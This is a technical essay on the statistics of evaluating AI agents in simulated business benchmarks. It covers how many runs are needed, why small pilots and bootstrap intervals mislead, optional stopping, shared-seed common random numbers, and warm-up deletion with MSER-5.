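Halving the gap Δ between two models quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula divides by the gap squared. When both models have the same standard deviation σ, the formula becomes roughly 16 × σ²/Δ². Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used this version to calculate that telling two harnesses apart takes 39 to 113 runs. The same formula gives the 9 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend for a two-point gain and the 36 they recommend for a one-point gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies it to repeated training of models by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). With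 a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 training runs per method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99.

The first row of the table gives too few runs. The formula assumes that the standard deviations are known, but two runs per model estimate them poorly, so the multiplier must rise from 1.96 to a t value of more than 4.3. With two runs each, the expected gap between first and last place is only 3.3 standard errors, and the test would miss it more than half the time. Four runs each would be enough if the balances were normally distributed. The correction is smaller when there are more runs. It raises the second row from 13 runs to 14 or 15 and hardly changes the third.

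The same calculation can find the smallest gap that a fixed number of runs can reliably detect. With the typical *Business Arena* standard deviation of $38,800, and allowing for the t multiplier, five runs per model give 80% power only for gaps of about $79,000 or more. The minimum gap falls to about $51,000 with ten runs and $22,000 with fifty. No model in the published table leads the next by as much as $51,000.

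### Choosing a model takes fewer runs than proving it better

Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro's true lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is Δ = $19,621. The second column below gives the chance that n runs of each model put them in the wrong order, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −Δ / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / n). The third column gives the chance, using the normal approximation, that the interval for the lead lies entirely above zero.

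| Runs per model | Wrong order | Gemini significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | impossible, as one run gives no standard deviation |
| 5 | 30% | 8% |
| 10 | 22% | 12% |
| 47 | 5% | 38% |
| 136 | 0.3% | 80% |

With about 47 runs of each model, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order falls below 5%, but Gemini's lead would usually be too small to rule out luck. The significance test needs almost three times as many runs because the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for a 5% chance of the wrong order. The number of runs needed grows with the square of that figure, and (2.80 / 1.645)² is 2.9.

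The 47 runs are enough only for someone who already knows that a gap of that size exists and wants to find out which model is ahead. Nobody running a benchmark knows that in advance. If the models were equal, one of them would still finish ahead, and the comparison would not show that the order was due to chance. The test needs more runs because it also guards against mistaking a chance difference for a real one.

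The choice between the two standards depends on the consequences of a mistake. A shop owner choosing between two equally priced models can reasonably take the one with the higher average after ten runs, because picking the wrong one makes little difference if the models are close. A company that advertises its model as the best should meet the stricter standard.

### Pilot runs give a poor estimate of the spread

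In practice, σ₁ and σ₂ have to be estimated from a pilot, a small first batch of runs, and these estimates are less precise than many people expect. The next table shows 95% ranges for the true standard deviation when a pilot of normally distributed scores gives an estimate of $40,000, and how that uncertainty affects a plan for 100 runs.

| Pilot runs | True standard deviation | Runs actually needed |
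|---|---|---|
| 5 | $24,000 to $115,000 | 36 to 826 |
| 10 | $27,500 to $73,000 | 47 to 333 |
| 20 | $30,400 to $58,400 | 58 to 213 |

A pilot of five runs underestimates the standard deviation about 59% of the time, so people who plan from a pilot that small will tend to schedule too few runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a recommendation by Colas and colleagues of at least 20 pilot runs, and advises adding a margin even then. A standard deviation from another benchmark is not a reliable substitute, because the spread depends on the combination of model, tasks and harness.

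The estimate of 136 runs has the same weakness, since it uses standard deviations from ten runs per model. Even if the $19,621 gap were exactly right, the number of runs needed could be from about 75 to 310.

### The observed gap is usually a bad target

The gap is even more uncertain, and it is probably too large when someone picks the leader after seeing the results. A model in first place is probably both good and lucky, and the luck will not repeat. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka say that choosing the widest gaps after the fact made their own run counts look too favorable.

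Small experiments make this worse if only significant results get attention. Suppose again that Gemini's true advantage is $19,621 and that each model has ten runs. With the published standard deviations, the observed gap has to exceed about $54,700 to be significant. That happens in about one experiment in nine, and each of those experiments overstates the advantage by a factor of at least 2.8. A follow-up study sized to detect such a gap would have about an eighth of the runs it needs.

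Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap does not help either. Jarmak calls this circular because it mostly restates the test result. A gap that only just reaches significance always gives a calculated power of about 50%.

A better target is the smallest gap that would change a decision. That gap may depend on the models' prices. If one model costs $5,000 more to run for a month, an advantage worth $2,000 over that month doesn't justify choosing it. *Comparing System Configurations* calls the range of differences too small to matter the indifference zone. In its example of two designs for an airport security checkpoint, the first handled an average of 9.76 passengers a minute over 10 runs and the second handled 9.10 over 12 runs. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.10 to 1.21, which excludes zero and so shows that the first design is faster. But if the airport cared only about gains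 above 0.2 passengers a minute, the interval would not settle whether the first design is worth having, because it includes gaps smaller than that.

We can also use the zone to show that two models are practically tied, if the whole interval lies inside it. This takes more runs than finding a winner. Given the standard deviations of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, it would take about 131 runs of each model to detect a true gap of $20,000 with 80% power. If the two were exactly equal, it would take about 176 runs of each to show with the same power that they are within $20,000 of each other.

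### Rare bankruptcies

All these formulas assume that averages are roughly normally distributed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that 11 of 12 groups of ten scores from their coding agents were consistent with a normal distribution, though a test on ten scores detects only large departures. Each score was also an average over 500 problems, which makes it closer to normal. The result of a year running one vending machine isn't averaged over separate problems, so there is less reason to expect it to be normal.

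In an invented case, model S always survives and ends with $9,500 on average. Model T ends with $10,000 on average in nine runs out of ten but goes bankrupt and ends with nothing in the tenth, so its true mean is $9,000. Excluding the bankruptcies, both have a standard deviation of $500.

S is better by $500, but 59% of five-run samples of T contain no bankruptcy, and T finishes ahead in nearly all of those. The comparison gives the wrong order 56% of the time, worse than chance, while the normal approximation predicts 36%. With twenty runs each, the true error rate (26%) is close to the predicted one (23%), but 80% power still requires nearly 300 runs. The estimate from a five-run pilot with no bankruptcies would typically be 16 runs at most, because the pilot would miss the main source of variation.

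Counting failures separately helps. If a model never fails in n runs, its highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is 45% after five runs, 26% after ten and 6% after fifty. GPT-5.6 Sol never lost money in its ten *Business Arena* runs, so its true rate of losing money could be as high as 26%. Distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 runs per model, according to the planning formula with p × (1 − p) as the variance for a failure rate p.

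### Testing with five runs

Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five training runs of the same reinforcement learning algorithm on a simulated running task, and two statistical methods both found a significant difference. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, meaning that two equal algorithms would produce a gap at least that large 3.1% of the time. The bootstrap gave an interval for the gap of 259 to 1,564 points, which excludes zero.

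One such accident doesn't discredit Welch's test, which should give a false positive in one comparison out of twenty. The bootstrap has a more serious problem with only five runs. It draws five scores at random from the five observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. The method doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve, which makes it attractive for lopsided results, but it treats the five observed scores as the full range of results the model can produce. If no observed run ended in bankruptcy, the resampled sets won't include a bankruptcy either.

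The bootstrap interval is also too narrow. For the balances of $4,000, $7,000, $8,000, $9,000 and $12,000, the t-interval was $4,380 to $11,620, while the bootstrap gives roughly $5,700 to $10,300. The bootstrap doesn't widen the interval for small samples as the t multiplier does, and resampling five values understates their spread by about 11%. For two models with five runs each and normal scores, these effects together raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 12%. Jarmak reports a similar rate, about 10% for fewer than ten runs, from an experiment by Colas and colleagues. Welch's test came closer to 5% in that experiment but still exceeded it in small samples, so Colas and colleagues suggest using a stricter significance level.

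A permutation test is another option for small samples. It pools all the scores, splits them into two groups in every possible way, and counts how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the observed one. If the two models have identical score distributions, the test's false-alarm rate is at most the stated level, whatever the shape of the distribution. However, three runs per model can't produce a significant result at the 5% level. They allow only 20 splits, and even if every run of one model beats every run of the other, two of the 20 are as extreme as that, which gives a p-value of 10%. The lowest possible p-value is 2.9% with four runs each and 0.8% with five.

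### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers who get an unclear result after ten runs will naturally add a few more and test again. If they stop as soon as the gap is significant, the false-positive rate rises above 5%, because each test is another chance for random variation to produce a significant gap. With normally distributed scores and two equal models, five evenly spaced tests raise the rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%.

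*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured the effect of repeated checking by simulating six equally good models and checking the results 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly separated some of the models in 30 to 51% of the simulations. With a single check planned in advance, the same methods were wrong less than 4% of the time, so repeated checking caused most of the errors.

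The simplest remedy is to plan a small number of looks and divide the 5% among them. An experiment with two looks, for example, can test at 2.5% each time. This is slightly stricter than necessary, but it requires only an ordinary t-table.

### Letting the data set the number of runs

Researchers can safely use early runs to decide how many more to make, as long as the decision depends on the spread of the scores and not on which model is ahead. The statistician Charles Stein published a two-stage procedure of this kind in 1945. The researcher chooses how narrow the final confidence interval should be, runs a pilot, calculates the total number of runs from the pilot's standard deviations, and completes the remaining runs without doing any significance tests in between.

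In Law's motor-vehicle office example, 25 runs, each simulating one day, gave an average wait of 5.68 minutes, plus or minus 1.10. Reducing that margin to 0.37 minutes, about a third, takes nine times as many runs, or 225 in total. The same calculation applies to the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a margin of $54,700 after ten runs of each model. Reducing the margin to $20,000 would take 10 × (54,700 / 20,000)², or about 75 runs of each, of which 65 would be new.

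This calculation keeps the pilot's t multiplier of 2.12, although the multiplier for 75 runs would be 1.98. The larger value allows for the risk that the pilot understated the spread. Stein's procedure guarantees the stated confidence for the mean of a single model with normal scores, whatever the true standard deviation. The version used here, for a gap between two models with unequal spreads, is a good approximation.

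In a sequential version, the researcher recalculates the margin after each new run of both models and stops once the margin is below the target. In the same example, that would probably happen at about 66 runs per model, with no need for a large pilot multiplier. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents software that applies this idea to tests of language models. The software uses Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior assumption with the data, and stops when the estimate of performance is precise enough for its purpose.

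Bankruptcies can make this rule fail too. Until the first one occurs, a model like T looks both better and steadier than it is. In 35% of experiments comparing S and T, no bankruptcy occurs in the first ten runs. With a target margin of $500, the rule would usually end those experiments by the tenth run, with T ahead. Requiring at least 30 runs would reduce that share to 4%. The researcher has to set the minimum before the first run, by judging how rare a disaster the comparison should catch.

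Checking the order after every round requires an anytime-valid test, which keeps its error rate however often people look. The method that Gao and colleagues use works like a bet that A is better than B. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, and each round multiplies it by a factor above 1 if the scores favour A strongly enough and below 1 if they don't. The researchers set the factors so that the stake isn't expected to grow unless A is better. If A isn't better, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, so reaching 20 in any round is significant at the 5% level. A test in both directions would need a stake of 40.

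On a set of school mathematics questions, this method resolved 41 of 45 pairs of models after only two rounds, but each round contained the whole question set. A business simulation gives one number per model per round, so it would need many more rounds. The method also requires scores between a fixed minimum and maximum, and a bank balance has no natural maximum. A benchmark would have to set a cap in advance and count any higher balance as equal to it, and with a generous cap the method takes longer to resolve a pair. If the money runs out first, Gao and colleagues leave the pair unresolved, and a leaderboard can do the same by giving both models the same rank.

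## Should every model face the same simulated world?

Every model should face the same worlds, but a benchmark needs more than one. A world is everything the world seed fixes, such as the weather, customer demand and the day a supplier goes out of business. When two models face the same worlds, some of the luck cancels out of their comparison. When they face only one, as in *Business Arena*, the result still depends on how well that world suits each model, however many runs each model gets.

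### How shared luck cancels

Simulation researchers use the term common random numbers for giving competing systems the same environmental randomness. The benefit follows from the formula for the variance (the squared standard deviation) of a difference between two scores, X and Y:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 × Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. It is zero for independent runs in separate worlds, so the two variances simply add up. In a shared world, a rainy summer lowers both models' sales, the covariance is positive, and the difference varies less. Here is an invented case with four shared worlds:

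| World | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 3 | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| 4 | 45 | 35 | 10 |

The two variances are 1,150 and 1,283, and the covariance is 1,208, so the variance of A's lead is about 17. The average lead is 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 16.5. If the same eight scores had come from eight separate worlds, the interval would be −50 to 70.

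To get the narrow interval, the analyst has to calculate the lead in each world first and then the standard deviation of those leads. The formula for two independent sets of runs would give the wide interval even though the worlds matched.

The covariance can also be close to zero, if the world hardly affects the scores or affects each model in an unrelated way, and then sharing worlds doesn't help. The covariance is negative if the same events help one model and hurt the other. If one agent stocks cold drinks and the other stocks soup, a hot summer raises the first agent's score and lowers the second's, so the difference between their scores varies more when they share worlds than when they don't.

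### Why one seed can still produce two worlds

Two models can face different worlds even when both runs use the same world seed. Many simulators draw all their random numbers from a single sequence, as they need them. If model A orders stock on day 1, which requires a random delivery time, and model B doesn't, later events can get different random numbers in the two runs.

| Next number in the sequence | Its use in A's run | Its use in B's run |
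|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | customers on day 1 | customers on day 1 |
| 0.12 | delivery time of A's order | customers on day 2 |
| 0.55 | customers on day 2 | customers on day 3 |
| 0.38 | customers on day 3 | customers on day 4 |

The random number that gave A a fast delivery gives B a nearly empty street on day 2. From then on, the two agents have different customers every day, even though they share a seed.

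The remedy is to tie each random number to the decision it is used for. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) does this for disease models, which simulate thousands of individual people. Each kind of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected, has its own sequence of random numbers. At each time step, the program resets that sequence and jumps to a position that depends only on the date. Each person then takes the number a fixed distance from that position, called a slot. An extra infection in one simulation therefore doesn't change anyone else's numbers.

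*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a football benchmark, gets the same result with a counter-based generator, which calculates each number directly from the seed and a key made up of the purpose, the entity and the day, rather than taking the next number in a sequence. A player's injury draw on a given day is therefore the same however many transfers the agent has made.

The hard cases are things that exist in only one of the two simulations. If a vaccine saves a woman who later has a child, numbering people in order of birth would shift the slot of everyone born afterwards. Klein and colleagues avoid this by deriving a baby's slot from the parent's random numbers. A business simulator has the same problem with purchase orders, which it can avoid by keying the delivery time to the supplier, product and date instead of the order number.

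### How much does matching save?

Klein and colleagues compared this method with the usual single sequence of random numbers. Both methods used the same seeds for the two scenarios in each comparison, so the savings came from keeping the random draws aligned between the scenarios.

In a model of severe bleeding after childbirth, matching reduced the number of simulations needed to estimate a treatment's effect on deaths with the same precision. The reduction was by a factor of 38 when the treatment reached 10% of women and a factor of three when it reached 90%. In a model of HIV prevention, the reduction for estimating infections averted shrank over time, from a factor of 24 after five years to 2.3 after twenty and 1.4 after fifty.

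The savings shrink because a large change, or a small one with a long time to spread, alters almost every simulated person's life. The random numbers still match, but the people receiving them are in different situations. Replacing one AI model with another changes nearly every decision in a run, so a year-long business benchmark probably resembles the cases where the savings are smaller.

### What no seed can match

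Giving two models the same simulated world still leaves differences due to randomness in each model's own sampling. Even if a benchmark could use the same random numbers to choose both models' tokens, their texts would soon diverge because the models assign different probabilities to those tokens.

A language model that plays a supplier or customer has the same problem, and its replies also depend on what the agent wrote. *E-Commerce Bench*, in which agents run online shops for a simulated year, reduces this problem by using a program with seeded random numbers to set each supplier's prices and decide whether to accept offers. A language model only puts those decisions into words, and if it states the wrong price, the program rejects the deal.

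The wording still differs between runs, and suppliers' advertised delivery times can too. This may affect scores, because some suppliers are frauds and an agent has to detect several of the scams from the text.

For this reason, the best published results for shared seeds probably overstate how much they would help with language-model agents. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) simulated an economy of 100 households whose government learns a tax policy by reinforcement learning. One version of the government could also pay a basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and on the government's goal.

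When the government's goal combined income and equality, the basic income appeared to lower the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039, with 44 simulations in total. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same simulations as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

But in that study, the seed fixed everything, including the randomness in learning, and the two governments differed in only one policy tool. Sharma suggests that a given seed usually led both versions to broadly the same kind of tax system. Two language models with unseeded sampling have much less in common.

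If two models' scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, n runs of each model in shared worlds measure the difference between their average scores as precisely as n / (1 − r) runs of each in separate worlds. Separate worlds therefore require ten times as many runs when the correlation is 0.9, but only about 1.4 times as many when it is 0.3.

Pairing also has a small drawback. The paired interval is calculated from one lead per world, so it needs a larger t multiplier. With three worlds, the multiplier is 4.30 instead of 2.78, and the paired interval is typically narrower only if the correlation is at least 0.58. With ten worlds, a correlation of 0.14 is enough.

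### Ten runs in one world, or one run in ten?

To compare these designs, it helps to divide a score into parts:

score = model + world + model-by-world interaction + run noise

The model part is how well the model does on average over all worlds, and the world part is how easy a world is on average for all models. The interaction is how much better or worse a model does in a world than you would expect from those two parts. Run noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same model in the same world.

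*E-Commerce Bench* has events that could easily produce an interaction between model and world. In its simulated January, a four-day winter storm doubles demand for food and cuts demand for sports goods to a fifth. A model that tends to open food shops early in the year gains from this storm in every run, but it might be no better than its rivals in a year without the storm.

Let w, i and e be the standard deviations of the world part, the interaction and the run noise. Each of two models has r runs in each of K worlds. If the interactions of the two models are independent, the variance of the estimated difference between them is:

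shared worlds: 2 × (i²/K + e²/(K × r))

separate worlds: 2 × (w²/K + i²/K + e²/(K × r))

Testing every model in the same worlds removes the effect of world difficulty (w) from the comparison, because an easy world raises both models' scores equally. It doesn't remove the effect of some worlds favoring one model over another (i), which shrinks only as the number of worlds (K) grows. If each model gets a fixed total of K × r runs, with r runs per world, the noise between runs adds the same error however the runs are divided, so it's best to use as many worlds as possible.

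The next table uses standard deviations of 30 for the world, 20 for the interaction and 40 for run noise, with ten runs per model.

| Design | Variance of the estimated difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One shared world, ten runs in it | 2 × (400 + 160) = 1,120 | 33 |
| Two shared worlds, five runs in each | 2 × (200 + 160) = 720 | 27 |
| Ten separate worlds for each model, one run in each | 2 × (90 + 40 + 160) = 580 | 24 |
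| Five shared worlds, two runs in each | 2 × (80 + 160) = 480 | 22 |
| Ten shared worlds, one run in each | 2 × (40 + 160) = 400 | 20 |

One shared world is the worst design here, even though it removes the world part completely. Even with unlimited runs in that world, the standard deviation would fall only to 28, which is still higher than with ten runs in ten separate worlds. Most of the improvement comes from the first few extra worlds, so five worlds with two runs each are almost as good as ten with one run each.

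More runs in a single world can also make a wrong conclusion look more certain. Suppose the two models are equally good on average over all worlds. With ten runs each in one shared world, an ordinary t-test would find a significant difference in about 28% of experiments. With a hundred runs each, that rises to about 70%. One model really does do better in that world, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it is better in general.

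Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach the same advice for ordinary question sets, where a question plays the part of a world. They tested agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents. Most agents tried each question 64 times. The variance of an agent's average score over n questions with T attempts each is:

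b²/n + v²/(n × T)

Here b is the standard deviation between questions and v is the standard deviation between attempts at the same question. For a fixed total number of attempts, only the first term depends on how many questions they are spread across, so Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using every available question before adding more attempts per question. In their example, b² is five times v² and the budget is 400 attempts. Using 100 questions with four attempts each gives a standard error 68% lower than using ten questions with 40 attempts each. Using 400 questions once each would reduce it by another 47%.

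That example assumes more consistent agents than the ones they measured. The ICC they report is the share of variance that comes from differences between questions, whereas the ICC for *Business Arena* concerned differences between models. A ratio of five corresponds to an ICC of 0.83, and the measured values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The advice still holds, because even at 0.30 the larger set of questions would give a standard error about 61% lower.

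The paper's own confidence interval formula is inconsistent with this reasoning because it treats all n × T attempts as independent. With 50 questions, 64 attempts each and an ICC of 0.7, it would understate the uncertainty about performance on new questions by a factor of almost seven.

### Why some repeats are still worth making

Running each model once per world is enough to compare two models, since the spread of the leads across worlds already includes both interaction and run noise. But one run per world can't separate interaction from noise. If a model goes bankrupt in world 7, nobody can tell whether that world is hard for it or it was unlucky. Running each model twice in each world makes it possible to estimate the run noise, and the variation in the leads that remains after accounting for that noise is an estimate of the interaction.

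That estimate helps in planning the next comparison. If the interaction is close to zero, repeats are as useful as new worlds. The run noise also matters to someone who will operate a single shop. Mustahsan and colleagues found that estimating an agent's consistency takes many repeats. Their ICC settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on the more structured tasks and took at least 32 on complex reasoning.

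Repeats also make sense when worlds are expensive. A new seed costs nothing, but a new product catalogue or a calendar of events based on real data takes work. The most efficient number of runs per world is then:

r = (e / i) × √(cost of a world / cost of running every model in it once)

With the standard deviations used above, e / i is 2. If building a world costs as much as four runs of every model, the best number is four runs per model in each world. If building a world costs nothing, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one run per model in each world.

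### How existing benchmarks choose their worlds

*E-Commerce Bench* gave 18 models five runs each in one world. Every agent starts with ¥100,000 and faces the same 576 suppliers and calendar of events. Two runs with identical actions end with the same amount of money, so the paper argues that differences in outcome come entirely from the agent's policy and not from chance.

But a model's decisions also involve chance. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs and still averaged ¥702,000, and Qwen3.7-Max's results ranged from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790.

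Five runs were enough to show that GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged ¥1,431,000, did better in that year than Fable 5, which averaged ¥805,000. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly ¥230,000 to ¥1,020,000. We can't tell from these runs how much of the lead would remain with a different calendar. The fixed world works better for studying behaviour, such as how much money each model loses to dishonest suppliers, because every agent deals with the same suppliers.

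In the solo version of the football benchmark, each model runs a club for 20 simulated years against 15 scripted rivals. Wang and colleagues ran 15 models once on each of three seeds (1, 1024 and 2026). The standard deviation of a model's three scores ranged from 0.15 points for Kimi K2.6 to 22.73 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With only three scores, the true standard deviation could be from about half to more than six times the estimate.

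The published averages and the scores for seed 1 also reveal how each model did on the other two seeds.

| Model | Seed 1 | Average of the other two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 94.6 | 89.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.2 | 79.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 89.7 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5 | 87.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.3 | 26.7 |

The 15 models scored on average about 7 points higher on seed 1 than on the other seeds, a difference of almost three standard errors, so seed 1 was probably an easier world. A model tested only on seed 1 would have had an unfair advantage over one tested only on the other seeds. Testing every model on the same seeds removes that advantage.

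The models' order still changes from seed to seed. Muse Spark 1.1 came second on seed 1 but was about level with the sixth-placed model on the other two, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from eighth to third. With one run per seed, these changes could come from interaction between model and seed, run noise or both. First place is also uncertain, because Fable 5's average lead over Kimi K2.6 is 2.5 points and the 95% interval extends about 13 points either side. Wang and colleagues warn that three seeds are too few to rank any single pair of models.

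If all models face the same known worlds, developers can tune their models to them. The football benchmark guards against this by combining each public seed with a secret value and revealing the resulting seed only after a round of testing closes. Outsiders can then replay every run, and the next round can use new worlds.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had eight agents compete in a simulated market for 500 days. One lineup contained eight language models, and each of eight others replaced a different model with a scripted manager. Running all nine lineups on seeds 11, 29 and 47 gave 27 markets and 24 scores per model. For each seed, the market's random numbers stayed the same across lineups, and each company's random numbers were tied to its seat, so replacing one agent didn't change its rivals' draws.

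Those 24 scores still come from only three seeds, so a seed that suits one model can raise eight of that model's scores at once. Yan and colleagues also ran all nine lineups two more times on seed 11. Some models swapped ranks in individual repeats, and the average for Qwen 3.8 Max, slightly positive in the main results, became negative.

They also measured how each model's presence affected each rival's score, which gave 56 effects. Noise is a bigger problem here because all the agents sample new decisions in every market and react to one another. The paper describes four of the 56 effects as relatively stable because the mean was larger than the standard deviation over five observations. If scores are normally distributed, a true effect of zero passes this test about 9% of the time, so about five of the 56 would pass by chance. Three of the five observations also share a seed, which makes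 the test easier to pass. The four effects are therefore not good evidence that any particular model helps or harms another.

The last design mixes a fixed world with random events. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents EnterpriseArena, where an agent manages a lender's finances for 132 months. The economy follows one fixed path based on historical data, but each of the company's operating indicators has independent random noise added every month. When the agent tries to raise money, chance affects whether it succeeds, how much of the requested sum arrives and how many months that takes. Only 16% of runs survived to the end, and a run that fails scores zero, so one missed loan can decide a run's whole score.

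Common random numbers can handle such events without forcing the same outcome on every agent. Suppose the number for a loan request in month 40 is 0.42, and a request succeeds if the number is below the company's chance of success. A company with a 50% chance gets the loan, and a heavily indebted one with a 30% chance doesn't. Both requests used the same number, so the different outcomes come from the debt the agents had already taken on.

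## Does the ranking depend on where a run starts and how long it lasts?

The ranking can depend on both the starting point and the length of a run. In one 20-year run of the football benchmark, the model that led at both the five-year and ten-year marks finished twelfth. Whether that is a fault depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, the difficult first weeks of a business should count in a test of starting one, but not in a test of running an established one.

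### A shop that closes and a factory that never stops

A shop opens empty at nine and closes at five, and its owner wants to simulate how many customers it serves in a day. This is a terminating simulation, which has a defined start and end that are part of the question. The simulated shop should start empty because the real shop is empty at nine.

A factory that runs day and night has no such end. Its owner wants to know the long-run output per hour, and a simulation that starts with idle machines and no half-finished goods will understate it. The owner is asking about a steady state, in which output still varies from hour to hour but its distribution no longer depends on the starting conditions or changes over time.

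Either question can apply to the same equipment. Nakayama uses the example of a cash machine that is open either during business hours or around the clock. If it is open only during business hours, the waiting times of successive customers never reach a steady state, because the first customer each morning never waits. The daily average wait may reach a steady state, but not if it depends on the weekday or the season.

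Initialization bias is the error in a steady-state estimate caused by an unrepresentative starting state. The textbook chapter *Statistical Analysis Techniques for Warmup Detection* gives an example with a queue that starts empty and has a long-run average wait of 1.63. Ten runs of 20 customers each gave an average of 0.68, and all ten run averages were below the long-run value. More runs of that length would narrow the confidence interval but not remove the bias.

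A bias that is the same for every system cancels out when they are compared, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But if some systems take longer to get going than others, the bias differs between them and can change the ranking.

### How MSER-5 chooses the cut

The usual remedy is to delete the first part of each run, called the warm-up period. Deleting too little leaves some bias, and deleting too much wastes data and makes the estimate noisier. Hoad, Robinson and Davies, in *Automating Warm-up Length Estimation*, found 44 published methods for this problem. They wanted one that software could apply without human judgment, and only MSER-5 did well enough in their first tests for them to pursue it further.

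MSER-5 first averages the data in groups of five. It then tries deleting none of these averages, the first one, the first two and so on, and calculates this for each choice:

(sum of squared deviations of the remaining averages from their mean) / (number remaining)²

The method chooses the cut that gives the lowest estimated squared standard error for the mean of the remaining observations. To calculate this estimate, it divides the sum of their squared deviations from that mean by the number of remaining observations, which gives roughly the variance, and then divides by that number again.

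Suppose a new shop runs for 50 days, and its average daily profit in each five-day period is $2, $8, $14, $21, $19, $20, $22, $18, $21 and $19.

| Averages deleted | Mean of the rest | Sum of squared deviations | Number remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16.40 | 386.4 | 10 | 3.86 |
| 1 | $18.00 | 156.0 | 9 | 1.93 |
| 2 | $19.25 | 43.5 | 8 | 0.68 |
| 3 | $20.00 | 12.0 | 7 | 0.24 |
| 4 | $19.83 | 10.8 | 6 | 0.30 |
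| 5 | $20.00 | 10.0 | 5 | 0.40 |

Deleting three averages, or 15 days, gives the lowest value and raises the estimated daily profit from $16.40 to $20. Deleting more barely reduces the spread and leaves less data. If the best cut falls in the second half of the series, Hoad and colleagues reject it and collect more data.

The formula works even though it doesn't measure bias directly. *The problem of the initial transient (again), or why MSER works* (White and Robinson, 2010) supports the explanation that it approximately minimizes the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

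### How well the method works

Hoad and colleagues tested MSER-5 on artificial series of 1,000 points, for which they knew the true mean and where the start-up effect ended. They varied the effect's size, length and shape, among other things, to get 2,016 kinds of series, and generated each kind 100 times.

After the cut, a 95% confidence interval contained the true mean in about 80% of cases, compared with less than 8% without a cut. When the method found an acceptable cut, it removed at least 95% of the bias in 64% of cases. This success rate was 76% for series that averaged five runs and 52% for single runs, because averaging makes the start-up effect easier to see. The method performed worst when successive values were strongly correlated, as they are in a business's daily balances.

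MSER-5 correctly deleted nothing in about 71% of series with no start-up effect. It was less reliable with series that were still warming up at the end, where any cut is wrong. Among these, excluding series with a constant shift, which no method could have detected, only 61% of the cuts fell in the second half and led to a rejection. An acceptable cut is therefore weak evidence that a series has settled.

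### Most business benchmarks should keep their first days

Vending-Bench 2 is a terminating simulation. The agent starts with $500 and an empty machine, and Andon Labs tells it that only its bank balance after one year counts. These starting conditions are part of what the benchmark tests, because the agent's job includes finding suppliers while it has little cash.

Leaving out the early days changes what the benchmark measures and can change the ranking. Suppose model M has $900 on day 60 and ends the year with $9,000, while model N has $2,500 on day 60 and ends with $9,500. N wins over the full year, but M wins if we count only gains after day 60, with $8,100 against $7,000. M's larger gain partly reflects its slow start, which left it more room to grow.

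Deleting the start of each run can also hide failures. In *E-Commerce Bench*, customers' payments stay in escrow for nine days, and no run had any settled revenue before day 15. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs, both times on day 17. An analyst who deleted January and averaged the remaining daily profits would have no data from those two runs. GPT-5.5 averaged ¥702,000 across all five runs, so the other three must have averaged well over ¥1 million. Leaving out the bankruptcies would therefore move GPT-5.5 from behind Fable 5 to ahead of it.

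### When a warm-up period makes sense

A company that wants an agent to take over an established shop cares about steady-state daily profit, so the weeks spent building up stock from nothing are irrelevant. A benchmark can exclude those weeks from the score or start each run from a realistic state.

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) puts its agent in charge of an online clothing shop with 18 months of history, including 3,320 past orders, about 2,500 customers and some unfinished work. The business is established, but the agent starts with no experience of running it. If the claim is about an agent that knows its shop well, the agent's first weeks still need to be excluded from the results.

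The starting point may also affect who scores higher. Raghuvanshi and colleagues found that human experts outscored a scripted manager on a task that begins with rebuilding the shop, and no model matched that manager's average score across the tasks. On a task of routine operation, the best model scored 0.736 and the experts scored 0.539. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two tasks also allow different numbers of actions and the human scores came from one selected result per task and seed.

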